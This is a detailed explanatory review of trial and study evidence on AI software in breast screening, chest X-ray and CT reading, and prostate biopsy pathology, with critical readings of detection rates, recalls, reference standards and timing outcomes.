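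Convergence would not rule out overdiagnosis, because standard screening also finds harmless cancers, perhaps a round or two later. If both groups had AI at the next round, the standard group's count of harmless cancers would catch up even sooner. A fall in advanced cancers would be more informative, since finding harmless tumours cannot cause one. So far, the AI group has had 82 tumours larger than 2 centimetres and the standard group 96, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. The difference favours AI but is not statistically significant (P is about 0.3). Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next screening round and the longer-term incidence of advanced cancers.

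### Other ways of using the software

Four other prospective studies gave the software different jobs, and their results vary accordingly.

| Study | Reading with AI | Compared with | Who was compared | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI score, with AI marks | Two radiologists | Randomised groups | +29% | +8%, not significant |
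| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | One radiologist plus AI | Two radiologists | Same women | +4% | Fewer false positives |
| PRAIM, Germany | Double reading with AI support | Double reading without it | Groups formed by radiologists' choice | +18% | −3%, not significant |
| AI-STREAM, Korea | One radiologist with AI support | One radiologist | Same women | +14% | No significant change |
| Third-reader study, Germany | Two radiologists plus AI | Two radiologists | Same women | +9.5% | +22% |

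In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and AI software each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm, so the team could count the cancers each combination of readers would have found. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). These intervals are much narrower than MASAI's, even though ScreenTrustCAD included about half as many women, because it compared readings of the same women and most cancers were counted for both sides of the comparison. AuntMinnie reported that replacing one radiologist with AI also reduced false positives.

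This design cannot show how many interval cancers each approach would leave, because a woman whose cancer only the second radiologist noticed still gets her diagnosis. The radiologists also made their initial readings without seeing the AI results. Hernström and colleagues think this may be one reason why MASAI, where radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks, found a larger gain. Another possible reason is that the two trials used different software.

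*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of 15,356 women, tested almost the same version of Transpara that MASAI used. The radiologists found 105 cancers, and the software led to ten more. This required 861 additional cases at consensus conferences and 149 additional recalls, or about 15 recalls for each extra cancer. In MASAI, there were 83 additional recalls and 76 additional cancers. An extra reader whose findings go to a consensus conference can only add recalls, whereas a MASAI radiologist who saw a low score could decide not to recall a woman for a doubtful finding.

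Nine of the ten extra cancers in the German third-reader study were invasive, and all nine were of the slow-growing "luminal A-like" type, so the German team raised the possibility of overdiagnosis. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, four of them triple-negative. This seems to conflict with MASAI, in which detection of triple-negative cancers rose. The German software found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often show up only as a subtle distortion, while an average radiologist found seven. In MASAI, however, the AI group had fewer lobular cancers than the standard group (31 and 40). All these numbers are small, and neither study reliably shows which types of cancer the software is good at finding.

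PRAIM is the largest of the five, with 463,094 women at 12 sites, and the closest to everyday practice. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that 64.5% of biopsies found cancer with AI support, compared with 59.2% without. But the radiologists chose whether to use the software. Those who did may have been more skilled or less rushed, or may have seen different women, and statistical adjustment cannot fully remove such differences.

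AI-STREAM took place in Korea's national programme, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. With AI, cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. A second human reader would also find extra cancers in such a system, and AI-STREAM does not show whether the software would do better.

### Why a pooled figure doesn't help

Ciurescu and colleagues combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and estimated that AI raised cancer detection by a factor of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but they advise readers not to use this figure. The trials tested different uses of AI, so their average does not describe the effect of any arrangement a screening programme could adopt. MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two working without it, ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and AI-STREAM gave AI to a radiologist working alone.

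The interval is also misleading because it includes a 17% fall in detection, although all three trials found an increase. Three differing results provide very little information about how much the effect varies, so the statistical method multiplies the standard error by about 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is wide mostly because of that uncertainty, not because of evidence that AI might lower detection.

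Ciurescu and colleagues separately pooled PRAIM with four other non-randomised studies and found an increase of 22%, with a much narrower interval of 8% to 37%. They are suspicious of this more precise result because non-randomised studies can all be biased in the same direction. In before-and-after studies, for instance, radiologists gain experience and equipment improves over the same period. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of MASAI's evidence as moderate and that of the non-randomised group as very low. The review's search ended in December 2025, a month before MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared.

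### What the trials leave open

No trial of AI-supported screening has measured deaths from breast cancer. MASAI recorded 175 interval cancers across both groups. Deaths will be fewer and take years to accumulate, so the trial is unlikely to show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Stage at diagnosis and advanced cancers in later rounds will have to serve as indirect evidence.

MASAI also tested one version of one program, on mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading unit. Other products may do better or worse. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 standalone tests of mammography software and found an average AUC of 0.89, but calculated that the AUC in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A newer version of the same software isn't necessarily better where it matters most. In *Performance across different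 versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score by about six percentage points, but brought no gain for interval cancers.

The results are hardest to apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Without a second reading to eliminate, most of MASAI's reduction in workload would disappear. American radiologists also recall far more women, about 9% in the large American study of first-generation software compared with 2% in MASAI. This leaves more false alarms to remove, but American radiologists also start from a different threshold for recall. AI-STREAM is closer to American practice because it studied single reading, but it was not randomised.

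MASAI used ordinary mammograms, but many clinics now use tomosynthesis, which builds up slices of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The study used past examinations, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if the software chose their cases.

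MASAI also can't show whether the software works equally well for women of different ethnic backgrounds. Neither Swedish clinics, as a routine, nor the trial recorded race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the population the trial drew on has an immigrant background. Few women at higher risk took part. Among the 2,173 with a history of breast cancer, radiologists found ten cancers with AI and eight without. They found none among the 113 with a moderate hereditary risk.

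Ciurescu and colleagues searched a trial registry in August 2026 and found further randomised trials, of 150,000 women in Norway, 400,000 in the United States and 8,000 in Czechia, that had enrolled participants but not yet reported results.

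## Does AI help with chest X-rays and CT scans?

Software often flags disease that radiologists miss on chest X-rays and CT scans, but there is less evidence that this benefits patients than in breast screening. A mark or alert from the software helps a patient only if the radiologist accepts it, a doctor orders any further tests needed, and the patient gets treatment that improves their health. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps. The British trial LungIMPACT followed patients from X-ray to treatment and found that faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses.

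### Aneurysms that only the software found

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall. Many cause no symptoms, but a burst aneurysm bleeds around the brain and is an emergency. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a study of 3,856 CT angiograms (CT scans that show the blood vessels) at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. Aidoc's software analysed every scan, but the radiologists wrote their reports without seeing its results. The study therefore covers only the software's output, the first step of the chain.

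The software found 84.6% of the aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8%. When the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the software. *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives the number of aneurysms that only the software or only the radiologists found. The other counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

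| Who reported an aneurysm | Real aneurysms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 0 |
| Software only | 55 | 46 |
| Radiologist only | 30 | 11 |
| Neither | Counted as 0 | – |

The 195 aneurysms counted are only those that the software or a radiologist found. The count omits any aneurysm that both missed, so both sensitivities are probably too high. If there were 20 such aneurysms, the software's sensitivity would be 77% and the radiologists' 65%.

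The software and the radiologists agreed on more than 96% of the scans, but aneurysms are so rare that a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them about as often. Agreement on positive scans is more informative. In *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026), an Aidoc program that looks for blood clots in the lungs matched radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 CT scans overall and on 93.75% of the positive ones, but neither figure shows whether the program or the radiologists were right when they disagreed.

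The aneurysm study's main result is a 39% increase in detection, calculated by dividing the 55 extra aneurysms the software found by the 140 the radiologists found. The study did not test whether radiologists using AI outperform those who do not, though O'Sullivan quotes the lead author, Shlomit Stein, as saying the result suggests they will. To gain the full 39%, radiologists would have to accept all 55 correct flags while also dealing with 46 false ones.

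The software found 18 extra aneurysms among inpatients and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four extra aneurysms and raised more false alarms than that. Most of the extra aneurysms were small. Stein points out that small ones can still be dangerous, depending on their shape and location, but the study did not follow the patients to see whether finding the aneurysms helped them.

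How much software adds also depends on how many radiologists read each scan. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested programs that look for bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 emergency examinations, 176 of which showed a bleed. The programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, but a second radiologist caught 16 of those. Together, the three programs could catch missed bleeds amounting to up to 14% of all bleeds in a hospital with one reader per scan, but less than 5% in a hospital with two.

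### When radiologists see the marks

Reader studies measure how the software's output affects radiologists' readings. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven such studies of lung nodules on CT. A nodule is a rounded spot up to 3 centimetres across, usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. The studies date from 2010 to 2022 and some tested the older type of software, so they are a poor guide to current products.

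Only three of the seven studies reported enough data to combine, and in those, readers with software found 14 percentage points more of the nodules (95% confidence interval 11 to 18), or 1.39 times as many (1.08 to 1.79). The ratio varied much more between studies than the gain in points did, probably because the readers started from very different levels. In the studies where the software gave a second read, unaided sensitivity ranged from about 21% to 74%. A 14-point gain increases detection by two-thirds for readers who start at 21%, but only by a fifth for those who start at 70%.

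The confidence intervals are hard to trust because the meta-analysis treats every reader's decision on every nodule as separate evidence, even though all seven studies were MRMC studies. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and think the intervals are probably too narrow, but the original studies did not publish the data needed to correct the problem.

The intervals are also narrow because the main analysis doesn't account for the added uncertainty of having only three studies. The team did account for it in the secondary results, using a method with the same multiplier of 4.3 as in the pooled figure for the three breast screening trials. Applied to the main result, that method would give an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.4 for the ratio, which would no longer be significant. The gain in points would still be significant, with an interval of roughly 6 to 22. Software probably helps readers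 find more nodules, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

False positives rose in four of the five studies that counted them, by between 5 and 186 nodules per 100 scans, and fell slightly in the other. Each one may lead to another scan, and Singh and colleagues note that radiologists using AI have recommended follow-up CT more often.

Some of the real nodules are not worth finding either. The gain was largest, about 16 points, for nodules of roughly 5 millimetres or less. American screening guidelines give priority to nodules over 6 millimetres, because smaller ones are very rarely malignant and finding them does not change a patient's care. The 13.5-point gain for nodules of about 6 to 10 millimetres matters more. These studies counted nodules, though, and most nodules are not cancer.

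### LungIMPACT

In England, a chest X-ray is often the first test for lung cancer. A general practitioner (GP) requests it, and a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer usually reports it after the patient has gone home. If the X-ray looks suspicious, the patient needs a CT scan and then an appointment at a specialist clinic. Under national guidance, the CT should take place within 72 hours of the X-ray, preferably on the same day.

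*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious X-rays up the queue. The study, LungIMPACT, ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that manage hospitals. The analysis included 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs. A commercial program, qXR, analysed all of them, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks.

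The team randomised days instead of patients. On days with prioritisation switched on, the program alerted the reporting staff to every X-ray it classed as abnormal. On the other days it sent no alerts.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | < 0.001 |
| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.31 |
| CT, if done within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 0.96 |
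| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.13 |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.84 |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 0.99 |

The median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because the two cover different people. The time to diagnosis covers the 558 of 86,945 patients who were diagnosed with lung cancer, while the time to CT comes from 13,347 scans, many done weeks or months later for unrelated reasons. The scans done within 14 days are a better test, and their timing did not change either. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis was also similar in the two groups. Of the outcomes in these studies, stage is the closest to a measure of patients' health, the last step in the chain.

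### Why a faster report did not help

Prioritisation saved 13 hours on a journey of 46 days, or about 1%, and the diagnosis would have come that much sooner only if every later step had also happened 13 hours earlier. The fastest quarter of reports arrived within 6.6 hours instead of 15.8, but the slowest quarter still took more than 93 hours, compared with 99 without prioritisation.

"The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. After the report, someone still had to contact the patient, arrange a CT scan and a clinic appointment, and bring the case to a meeting of specialists.

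According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, patients X-rayed on a day with prioritisation might be asked to wait for the result and then have a CT the same day, if possible. This hardly ever happened. Hospitals did 88 same-day CT scans with prioritisation and 84 without it. Within the recommended 72 hours, they did 241 with prioritisation and 236 without it.

In radioX, an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a same-day CT. Woznitza and colleagues reported that the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 (P = 0.03), without any AI. The trial had only 49 cancers, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger. radioX changed what happened after the X-ray, whereas LungIMPACT left that to each hospital's usual procedure in order to measure the effect of prioritisation alone.

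Woznitza and colleagues describe two smaller British evaluations in which waiting times also fell after hospitals introduced AI. In one, the time from X-ray to CT dropped from 6 days to 3.6. In the other, in Scotland, the average time to treatment dropped from 58 days to 51. Both services also reorganised their work when they introduced AI, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the software. The Scottish service added a radiologist, administrative support and a person to guide patients through the system.

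AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* covers a 2024 University of Maryland study in which an alert system for brain haemorrhage did not shorten reporting times or make radiologists more accurate. Alerts might be expected to matter more for a haemorrhage because treatment is urgent, but perhaps radiologists already read emergency head scans quickly. In LungIMPACT, by contrast, the benefit disappeared only after the report.

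Woznitza and colleagues call their result conclusive, which is nearly true for CT but less so for diagnosis. The confidence interval for CT scans done within 14 days runs from 9% faster to 10% slower, which is less than a day either way. For diagnosis, it runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. The team designed the trial to detect a difference of ten days, so a gain of a few days is still possible, though it is hard to see where it would come from when the CT scans were no earlier.

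### Did the software improve the reading itself?

LungIMPACT could not measure whether the software's marks help reporters notice more cancers, because reporters could see the marks in both groups. Any such help would apply equally on days with and without prioritisation, so it would not show up in the comparison. The trial's counts of 269 lung cancers with prioritisation and 289 without both come from reading with AI. Measuring the effect of the marks would require a third group of X-rays reported without them.

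Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge this limit but suggest that comparing AI with no AI would probably not show a meaningful difference. That doesn't follow from their results. An alert can save only the hours an X-ray spends in the queue, while a mark that makes a reporter notice an overlooked tumour could bring the diagnosis forward by months.

The evidence on reading comes from retrospective studies. Woznitza and colleagues cite one with 2,568 chest X-rays, in which radiologists' AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.81 when they used software, and another with 6,006, in which it rose from 0.861 to 0.886. In the first study, the software alone had an AUC of 0.96, so the radiologists' gain of 0.10 was less than half of the 0.25 gap between their unaided AUC and the software's. Some of these test sets included extra abnormal cases, and the usual doubts about reader studies also apply.

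### When the software and the report disagreed

The software and the final report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of the total. Experienced radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these and judged that 4,994, or 18.8%, had "actionable findings", meaning something that called for further tests or care. The paper's abstract overstates this as 6,750 of the 28,261, or 23.9%, because it includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Those were in less serious categories of disagreement, where the team had limited the number of reviews.

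For every 100 X-rays, this means about 30 disagreements, about six of which involve a finding that needs action. Three or four of those six would be incidental findings for the GP to follow up, and one or two would be a suspected lung cancer or a nodule that needs a CT.

A hospital that asked a second person to check every disagreement would therefore do a lot of work for a few important findings. In ordinary use, the reporter resolves each disagreement while reading the X-ray, and reporters told the team they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. But among the X-rays with a disagreement, the experts rejected 5,783 of the software's nodule flags and upheld 1,306, or more than four false flags for each correct one.

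The paper also reports that the software had a specificity of only 40% for opacities, the pale areas that can indicate infection or a tumour. This figure makes the software look worse than it is, because it is calculated only from the X-rays with a disagreement. If most of the other 65,000 X-rays had no opacity, the specificity across the whole trial would be about 85%.

The reporter may already have noted the actionable finding. For example, if the software and the report both noted a tumour but disagreed about whether the heart was enlarged, the X-ray still counted as a disagreement with an actionable finding. The experts suspected lung cancer on 672 of the X-rays they reviewed, but the team knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error. Expert review is also an imperfect standard, since doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers after disagreements in which the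 experts had seen nothing to act on.

The patients who turned out to have lung cancer give a better idea of what was missed. In this table, "abnormal" means abnormal for any reason, not only for signs of cancer.

| Report | Software | Patients with lung cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
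| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

For 53 patients, nearly one in ten of those with lung cancer, the software flagged the X-ray but the reporter called it normal. The reporters could see the software's marks and apparently dismissed them. These patients waited about ten weeks longer than those whose X-rays both the software and the reporter found abnormal, which is far more time than prioritisation could have saved.

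Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. Cancers that the person reading the X-ray misses tend to be fainter, and a few of the software's flags may have had nothing to do with the tumour. Sending everyone with a dismissed flag for a CT would mean scanning many healthy people. Woznitza and colleagues suggest combining the software's findings with each patient's underlying risk of cancer to decide which of these X-rays to review again.

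## Does AI make pathologists more accurate?

In laboratory tests, software helps pathologists find small cancers that they would otherwise miss. In hospitals, pathologists who use the software order fewer extra stains, but no study has yet shown that they make fewer wrong diagnoses. Errors are harder to establish than in radiology, because doctors can check a suspicious scan with a biopsy, but the biopsy result is itself a pathologist's opinion. Most of the evidence concerns prostate cancer, which pathologists often disagree about.

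### Reading and grading a prostate biopsy

A urologist uses a needle to take thin cores of tissue from the prostate, typically 12 to 18 according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin, colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. The pathologist searches every core for cancer, which may occupy less than half a millimetre of a single core.

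If the routine stain leaves doubt, the pathologist can order *immunohistochemistry*. The laboratory treats another slice with antibodies that attach to particular proteins and colour them. Normal prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells that cancerous glands lack, so a stain for basal cells helps tell the two apart. Pathologists often need this help because some harmless glands look like cancer and some cancers look harmless, as *Revolutionizing Pathology with Artificial Intelligence* explains. The extra stain costs money and delays the report. If the findings are still suspicious but inconclusive, the pathologist reports *atypical small acinar proliferation* (ASAP), and doctors keep monitoring the patient.

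Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. In Gleason pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed, in pattern 4 they are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5 hardly any glands remain. A biopsy's Gleason score is the sum of its most common pattern and the worst of the others, or double the pattern if there is only one. *Grade groups* put these scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Group 1 is 3+3, group 2 is 3+4, group 3 is 4+3, group 4 is any score of 8, and group 5 is 9 or 10. Men in group 1, and some in group 2, can often choose active surveillance, while doctors usually recommend treatment for the higher groups.

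Groups 2 and 3 contain the same two patterns and differ only in which is more common, so a small difference in judgement can change the group. In *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, six pathologists agreed very well on whether a biopsy showed cancer, with a kappa of 0.90. Agreement fell to 0.67 when they had to separate benign tissue, group 1 and the higher groups. *Reassessment of Prostate Biopsy Specimens for Patients Referred for Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* reports that a second reading of 123 biopsies, done without any software, changed the grade group in 25 (20%). In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, most disagreements were about whether tissue was pattern 3 or 4, or pattern 4 or 5.

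Pathologists can also miss cancer altogether, and then the reference standard is wrong too. In *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, software correctly flagged cancer that both the local pathologists and the central reviewers had missed in tissue from four patients.

### The Paige Prostate reader study

The software in that test was Paige Prostate, from the New York company Paige. It classifies each slide as suspicious or not and marks the most suspicious spot. Its developers trained it on more than 32,000 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Outlining every tumour on images of this size would have taken far too long, so they used only the diagnosis in each pathology report, a method called *multiple-instance learning*. The program scores each tile of a slide separately. If the diagnosis was cancer,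 at least one tile must contain it, so training raises the scores of the most suspicious tiles. If the tissue was benign, training lowers them. Over thousands of slides, the network learns which patterns appear only when there is cancer.

Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023) tested the program in *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*. Pathologists read 610 slides, each from one biopsy, first alone and then immediately again with the software's output. The abstract says there were 18 pathologists, and *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* repeats that figure, but only 16 completed the study. The published total of 19,520 readings matches 16 pathologists reading 610 slides twice.

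The pathologists could answer "cancer" or "no cancer", or defer the decision until they had an extra stain or a colleague's opinion. Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct. In its own analysis of the study, the FDA kept only one slide per patient, which left 527, and counted every deferral as a positive call, according to its decision summary in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*.

| Analysis | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
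|---|---|---|
| Raciti and colleagues, deferral counts as correct | 88.7%, 96.6% | 97.3%, 98.0% |
| FDA, deferral counts as positive | 89.5%, 96.8% | 88.4%, 89.5% (not significant) |

The method of counting deferred slides hardly affects sensitivity, because a deferred cancer counts as a success either way. It does affect specificity, because pathologists deferred about 9% of the benign slides. The FDA's figures also show how the average pathologist handled the 171 cancer slides.

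| Answer on cancer slides | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 129 | 137 |
| Deferred | 24 | 29 |
| No cancer | 18 | 5 |

The software led the average pathologist to reconsider about 13 slides first called benign and to defer about 11 of them. A deferral is a request for more information, which in practice would probably have led to the right diagnosis. Over all 527 slides, deferrals rose slightly, from about 57 to 60 per pathologist.

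Some of the gain might come from looking at each slide twice, as in any sequential study. Raciti and colleagues reply that the software was right in all 341 cases where a pathologist corrected an error. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software was right on about 96% of the slides anyway. If the pathologists had ignored it, perhaps ten of the 341 corrections would have contradicted it. None did, which suggests that the pathologists paid attention to the software, but doesn't show how many errors they would have noticed without it.

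The gain also varied widely between readers. Two general pathologists, who had found only about 75% of the cancers without AI, improved by 24 and 19 percentage points. The other 14 readers gained 5.3 points on average. The study had only two specialists in urological pathology, who gained 0.6 and 5.3 points.

Patients would benefit less than these figures suggest. About half the cancer slides had tumours no larger than half a millimetre, and each pathologist saw only one slide per case. A patient usually has many cores, often with cancer in several. If a pathologist misses 10.5% of cancerous slides and a man has three of them, the chance of missing all three is about 1 in 860, assuming the errors are independent. They won't be entirely, but missing a patient's cancer is clearly much rarer than missing it on one slide. The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than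 7.3%", its figure for the gain on single slides. When it authorised the program in 2021, it noted that the study had not evaluated the effect on patients' final diagnoses. Paige paid for the study, and most of its authors worked for the company and owned shares in it.

### Articulate Pro

The English study Articulate Pro tested the software in three hospital laboratories, in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) report the results in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, which calls the laboratories sites A, B and C without saying which is which. Eleven specialist pathologists reported 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI. This time the software also suggested Gleason grades, and the pathologists saw all of a patient's slides and could order any tests they wanted.

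| Phase | How pathologists worked | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without AI | 564 |
| 2 | Pilot of the second read | 59 |
| 3 | Own diagnosis first, then AI (second read) | 386 |
| 4 | AI available throughout (concurrent read) | 604 |

Phase 3 gives the most direct evidence on accuracy. The pathologist made a diagnosis, using extra stains if needed, and locked it before seeing the software's output. If the software disagreed with the pathologist on whether there was cancer, or on the highest grade, the pathologist had to order a stain or ask a colleague. This requirement did not apply to disagreements between grade groups 4 and 5, which seldom affect treatment.

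These rules sent 142 of the 386 cases for further checks, and pathologists chose to check 16 more. The final report differed from the locked one in 21 cases (5.4%). The grade changed in 19 of these, and in the other two a benign diagnosis became either cancer or ASAP. Boards of pathologists and treating doctors judged that five of the changes (1.3% of all cases) might have affected care. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 3%.

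The five changes differed in importance. One man's cancer went from group 3 to group 2, which made surveillance an option, but he chose treatment. Another went from group 2 to group 3, and his doctors no longer offered surveillance. A third went from group 3 to group 4, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting. The man with newly diagnosed cancer was in group 1 and went on surveillance, and the man with ASAP had further blood tests.

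The pathologist had already noticed the newly diagnosed cancer, a tiny spot they thought was probably benign. They considered ordering a stain but waited because they expected the software to flag the spot. Without the software, they might have ordered the stain straight away. Sequential reader studies have the same problem, because readers who expect the software's help may put off a decision.

### Were the changed diagnoses better?

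The study did not measure whether the new diagnoses were more accurate than the old ones, although its abstract concludes that AI "can enhance diagnostic accuracy". It had no independent panel, because waiting for one would have delayed patients' reports. The final diagnosis, made with AI, served as the reference standard, so every change counted as a correction.

The publication's table of changed cases raises another doubt, because the final grade matched the software's suggestion in only nine of the 19 cases with a new grade. In the other ten, the final grade differed from both the software's and the first pathologist's. In two of those ten, the software had suggested raising the grade from group 3 to group 4, but the final report lowered it to group 2. The second pathologist's opinion usually decided the final grade.

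The software may still have been useful for choosing which cases needed a second opinion. To test this, the hospitals would have needed to send a comparable set of cases to a second pathologist without AI. Rereading alone changed one grade in five in the study of 123 biopsies, so a change in 5.4% of cases does not by itself show that the software contributed. The second pathologists in Articulate Pro also knew what the first had concluded, as they would in ordinary practice, so their opinions were less independent.

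The same reference standard makes the software's own accuracy hard to judge. Across sites A and B, its specificity was 66% in phase 3 and 87% in phase 4. Browning and colleagues suggest that the small number of benign cases explains the gap, but a rough test gives a P value of about 0.001. Pathologists who saw the flags from the start may have accepted some that they would have rejected after locking their own diagnosis, so that false alarms were counted as correct. But benign diagnoses should then have become rarer, and they did not, so the cause remains unclear. The software missed only two definite cancers in phases 3 and 4, though a cancer that both it and the pathologist missed would have counted as benign.

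Comparing phase 1 with phase 4 does not settle the question either. The proportions of benign and cancerous cases and of the different grades did not change significantly. This rules out a large shift in diagnosis, but the grading of individual patients could easily have become better or worse, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel in the totals. Of the 19 grade changes in phase 3, 12 went up and seven went down.

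Site C abandoned phase 3 after 11 cases because data entry and compulsory checks took too long, so the figures of 5.4% and 1.3% come from two hospitals. The study was publicly funded. Two authors worked for Paige during the study, and the company helped with the design and writing but, according to Browning and colleagues, not with the analysis.

### A second study of changed grades

The Dutch study *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) has a similar but more extreme problem. Three specialists at two hospitals assessed biopsies from 130 patients, first alone and then with the grading version of Paige Prostate. The grade group changed in 30 of the 182 entries with a tumour (16.5%). Eleven of those changes were between groups 1 and 2, which can affect the choice between surveillance and treatment. The two readings agreed on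 whether there was a tumour in 279 of 283 entries.

This study used the pathologist's unaided reading as the reference standard, so the unaided grades were correct by definition and the software could only make them worse. The 16.5% therefore measures how often pathologists changed their minds, not how often they corrected an error. The abstract's conclusion that AI "may be a powerful tool to ensure more accurate patient management" goes beyond this measurement. The pathologists did become more confident in their grades, but that does not show they became more accurate.

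The percentage is three times that in Articulate Pro partly because the Dutch team counted biopsy entries, of which a patient could have several, while the English team counted patients, using only each patient's highest grade. In Articulate Pro, no patient moved between group 1 and a higher group.

Other research gives somewhat better evidence that software can improve grading. In *Evaluation of the use of combined artificial intelligence and pathologist assessment*, a study of biopsies from 240 patients, pathologists agreed with specialists on 69.7% of grades when working alone and 75.3% with a different AI tool. The specialists' grades are still opinions, but they were a separate standard. A surgically removed prostate gives a firmer check because the pathologist can examine the whole tumour instead of a few cores, but this check covers only men who had surgery. Browning and colleagues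 cite an earlier study in which biopsy grades agreed better with the grades of the removed prostates when pathologists had used Paige Prostate.

### Less staining, and sometimes faster reports

Articulate Pro has more convincing results on staining. This table compares phase 1 with phase 4, and the changes in time account for the mix of diagnoses.

| Site | Cases with extra staining, without and with AI | Mean hours from arrival to report, without and with AI | Adjusted change in hours (95% confidence interval) |
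|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9%, 24.1% | 163, 131 | −30.1 (−40.7 to −19.5) |
| B | 25.7%, 14.0% | 134, 140 | +6.4 (−7.8 to +20.6) |
| C | 40.0%, 20.7% | 303, 274 | −28.9 (−61.1 to +3.4) |

Staining requests fell by 12 to 19 per 100 cases, a statistically significant reduction at every site. The study did not randomise patients, so other changes over the two years might have contributed. The pathologists also knew that their requests were being counted. But a similar fall in three laboratories is unlikely to be due to chance or one local change. Only one of the eight pathologists who answered the final survey thought that the software might reduce staining requests, so they were probably not trying to produce this result.

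The evidence on speed is less consistent. At site A, reports were 30 hours faster, and all four pathologists there improved. Fewer stains can't be the main reason, because only about 15 in every 100 cases avoided them, and each of those cases would have had to be 200 hours faster to account for the whole difference. Site A had built the software into its laboratory computer system and used it on the most cases, which may have helped, but Browning and colleagues can't separate these explanations from other changes over time. Site B routinely has a second pathologist review every case before the treatment meeting, and that timetable may have left little time to save.

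Browning and colleagues suggest that cutting a day from the time each report takes could save British patients 100,000 days of waiting a year. This estimate assumes that the whole country would save about as much time as site A did. The average saving across the three sites, weighted by the number of prostate biopsies each laboratory handles in a year, was 13 hours. Both figures measure waiting time, not pathologists' working time.

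*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller Dutch trial, CONFIDENT P, that measured working time directly. The trial assigned 82 patients to reading with or without the software in alternating two-week blocks. It found no sign that the software saved time at the screen. A slide took a median of 139 seconds with AI and 112 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.2).

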